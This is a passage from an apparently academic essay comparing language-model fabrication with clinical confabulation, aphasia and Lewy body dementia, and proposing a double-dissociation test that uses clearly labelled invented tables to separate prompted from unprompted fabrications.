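A confabulating patient could once remember normally, but a model may never have had the ability it seems to lack. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call fabrication a structural outcome of the transformer. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, argues that a model's true and false statements come from the same process, so some errors would remain even with perfect training data. On this view, fabrication does not result from damage, so it is not a symptom that clinical categories can classify.

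One reply is that a comparison needs a reference point but not necessarily an injury. Clinicians rarely have test results from before a patient's illness, so they compare patients with other people, but researchers can compare a model with itself. In Serval's experiment, Qwen3-8B also had to keep a running count of the records, and it made no mistake in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 series, while any effect on how the model processed the current record was much smaller. The model had selectively lost an ability, even though nobody had damaged it.

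Training can also weaken an ability. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely than before. A model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence may therefore have given the same answer with less confidence earlier in training.

It also matters less than it seems that a model never learned a particular fact, because patients with severe amnesia who give a false account of yesterday often never formed a memory of that day. These patients have lost the ability to form memories, and perhaps the ability to check them. The baseline objection is strongest for models never trained to abstain, since they may have had no comparable ability to lose.

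### Whether a model believes what it writes

Dixit and colleagues called their paper on agents' false memories *Honest Lying*, a phrase that also describes confabulation in patients. "Honest" implies that the speaker believes the falsehood, but whether a model can believe anything is disputed.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models cannot hold beliefs because they are "not epistemic agents but stochastic pattern-completion systems". *Large Language Models as Inadvertent Models of Dementia with Lewy Bodies* (2026) similarly holds that a model that invents a citation "is not violating an internal norm of truth", since nothing in its operation treats truth as a constraint. That seems too strong, because probes can find information in some models' hidden states about whether an answer will be correct. Such information does not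 amount to a belief, though, especially if the model doesn't use it.

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* that terms such as "belief" can apply to a system if they help predict its behaviour, whether or not it has any experiences. By this standard, a model could be said to believe a falsehood if it gave the same false answer in different wordings and relied on it in later decisions. A model that names one protein variant in its first reply and another in its second doesn't stably believe either, yet this is the kind of error that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation.

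A false statement's influence on later output is not enough by itself to support the clinical comparison. In each of 20 series, Serval changed the count in one of Qwen3-8B's earlier answers by ten, and the model continued from the false number every time. A spreadsheet that adds one to the previous cell would also carry the error forward. When an accurate reminder preceded each later record, the model returned to the right count within two steps. Serval concludes only that the count depends on the earlier answers, and notes that several mechanisms could be responsible.

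The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would require more than behaviour or prediction. In *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), a published conversation with the chatbot Claude, he stresses that patients have feelings and may defend their accounts fiercely, while developers have trained chatbots to concede at once. He still prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination", but not because of any likeness to memory errors. He thinks the better parallel is Capgras syndrome, in which patients explain why a relative no longer feels familiar by saying that an impostor has replaced the relative. This parallel avoids the objection about a lived past, but it also removes much of the reason to expect spontaneous and provoked forms in models, because neurologists developed that distinction for memory disorders.

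The belief objection affects some of the proposed criteria more than others. Researchers can judge whether a question triggered a false statement, or whether the statement is elaborate, without deciding whether the model believes it. Schnider's action criterion depends more on belief, since packing a suitcase matters partly because it shows that the patient is convinced. Researchers can still test whether a false statement changes what a language model agent does next, but the result would not show conviction.

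### Aphasia and Lewy body dementia

De Boer and colleagues limited their comparison with confabulation to observable behaviour. Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, instead looked for similarities between the internal activity of language models and that of people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. They use "receptive aphasia" to mean a form in which speech is often fluent but comprehension is poor.

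Watanabe and colleagues treated brain activity as a ball rolling over a surface with dips, where each dip is a pattern the activity tends to settle into. From brain scans of people at rest, they calculated how long the activity stayed in each dip and how often it moved between them. In people with receptive aphasia, these movements were unusually uneven, with some much more common than others. Four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, were more similar to this group than to healthy people or patients with other kinds of aphasia.

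The result is fairly weak evidence about fabrication. Only six of the patients had Wernicke's aphasia, the type that the models most resembled, so the lack of a significant difference between them and GPT-2 is little evidence that they are alike. The models also received random inputs, and the researchers did not compare true answers with false ones, so a model might show the same activity when everything it wrote was correct. "We're not saying chatbots have brain damage," Watanabe said in the University of Tokyo's *AI overconfidence mirrors human brain condition* (2025).

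According to *From thought to language*, people with Wernicke's aphasia use invented words and often say little with clear content. But a model's false biography is usually easy to understand, which is why it can mislead. Aphasia does better illustrate how fluent speech can hide a serious deficit, and these patients often don't notice that others cannot understand them.

The 2026 paper on dementia with Lewy bodies relies on argument rather than measurements. In *Dementia With Lewy Bodies and Parkinson Disease Dementia*, Huang describes patients who fluctuate between alertness and drowsiness and may have hallucinations and difficulty moving. The 2026 paper attributes the hallucinations and fluctuations to "breakdowns in reality endorsement", meaning that the mind still produces content but no longer reliably judges what is real.

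This comparison gives more weight to variability than the others do. A model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another somewhat resembles a patient who has good and bad hours. But the model's variation comes from the wording and from random sampling, not from changes in alertness, and it involves no false perceptions. The paper also claims that models do not track whether "a proposition has been asserted before", which is too strong, since Qwen3-8B recognised most of the repeated codes in Serval's experiment.

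Neither rival comparison distinguishes false answers to questions from false statements that nobody asked for. Confabulation is therefore more useful for sorting fabrications, if the distinction holds in models.

### A test for the classification

A classification can be useful even if models and patients fabricate for entirely different reasons. Smith and colleagues suggest that a better metaphor can lead to new ways of understanding a model and even to ideas for future research. Harnad points out that nobody knows the mechanism of confabulation in patients either. Neurologists disagree about its causes but still find it useful to record which patients act on their false memories.

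A useful classification has to distinguish errors that respond to different interventions. In models, a double dissociation could be one intervention that mainly reduces prompted fabrications and another that mainly reduces unprompted ones.

Suppose they test an instruction that permits "I don't know" and a training method that discourages doubtful extra details. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of statements of that type that are false:

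| Condition | Answers to direct questions | Unrequested details |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 40% | 20% |
| Permission to abstain | 16% | 19% |
| Training on extra details | 39% | 6% |

A single scale of severity could not produce these results. If *s* is a model's overall tendency to fabricate, both percentages should rise with *s*. But the percentage in the first column is lower with permission to abstain than with the training (16% against 39%), and the percentage in the second column is higher (19% against 6%). The model must therefore have at least two tendencies that can change separately.

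The next set of invented results would fit a single scale:

| Condition | Answers to direct questions | Unrequested details |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 40% | 20% |
| Permission to abstain | 30% | 12% |
| Training on extra details | 18% | 5% |

Here the training is the stronger remedy, and any condition that lowers the rate of either spontaneous or provoked fabrication lowers both. A single overall fabrication rate would then describe the model about as well as two rates.

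One intervention would not be enough to tell these cases apart. If only 1% of a model's unrequested details were false to begin with, permission to abstain could halve its wrong answers without visibly reducing the false details, even if both kinds of error depended on the same tendency. If each percentage in the first table were based on 200 statements, the two decisive differences, 23 and 13 points, would have margins of error of about 8 and 6 points. The true margins would be somewhat larger because details from the same answer are not independent.

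The percentages have to measure the share of a model's statements that are false, not the number of false statements per answer. An instruction to be brief might cut the number of unrequested details from 300 to 100 and the number of false ones from 60 to 20. The number of false details would fall by two-thirds, but the model would be no more reliable, since 20% of the details would still be false. The questions should also cover the same facts as the unrequested details. Otherwise, one column might contain harder facts than the other.

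Other abilities of models have already been shown to change separately in this way. When Serval listed the codes that had already appeared before each new record, Qwen3-8B made about half as many recognition errors, but its running count went wrong in all 20 series. A single scale cannot explain why the same change improved recognition and made counting worse.

Chacón Sartori reports a double dissociation between acting and explaining. When a model chose compiler settings, its choices often worked even though its explanations were wrong. The reverse often happened when it tuned the training of a neural network, with correct explanations accompanying choices that failed. The gap between the two kinds of success changed by 61 percentage points from one task to the other. This difference is weaker evidence than a change within one task, because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

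The first table has real data for only some of its entries on fabrications. Kim and colleagues found that permission to abstain greatly reduced confident wrong answers to direct questions, but they did not measure unrequested details. Filling in the rest would show whether models have two kinds of fabrication, but not whether those kinds share causes with the two forms of confabulation in patients. That would take further evidence, such as a link between acting on outdated information and failing a two-run test.
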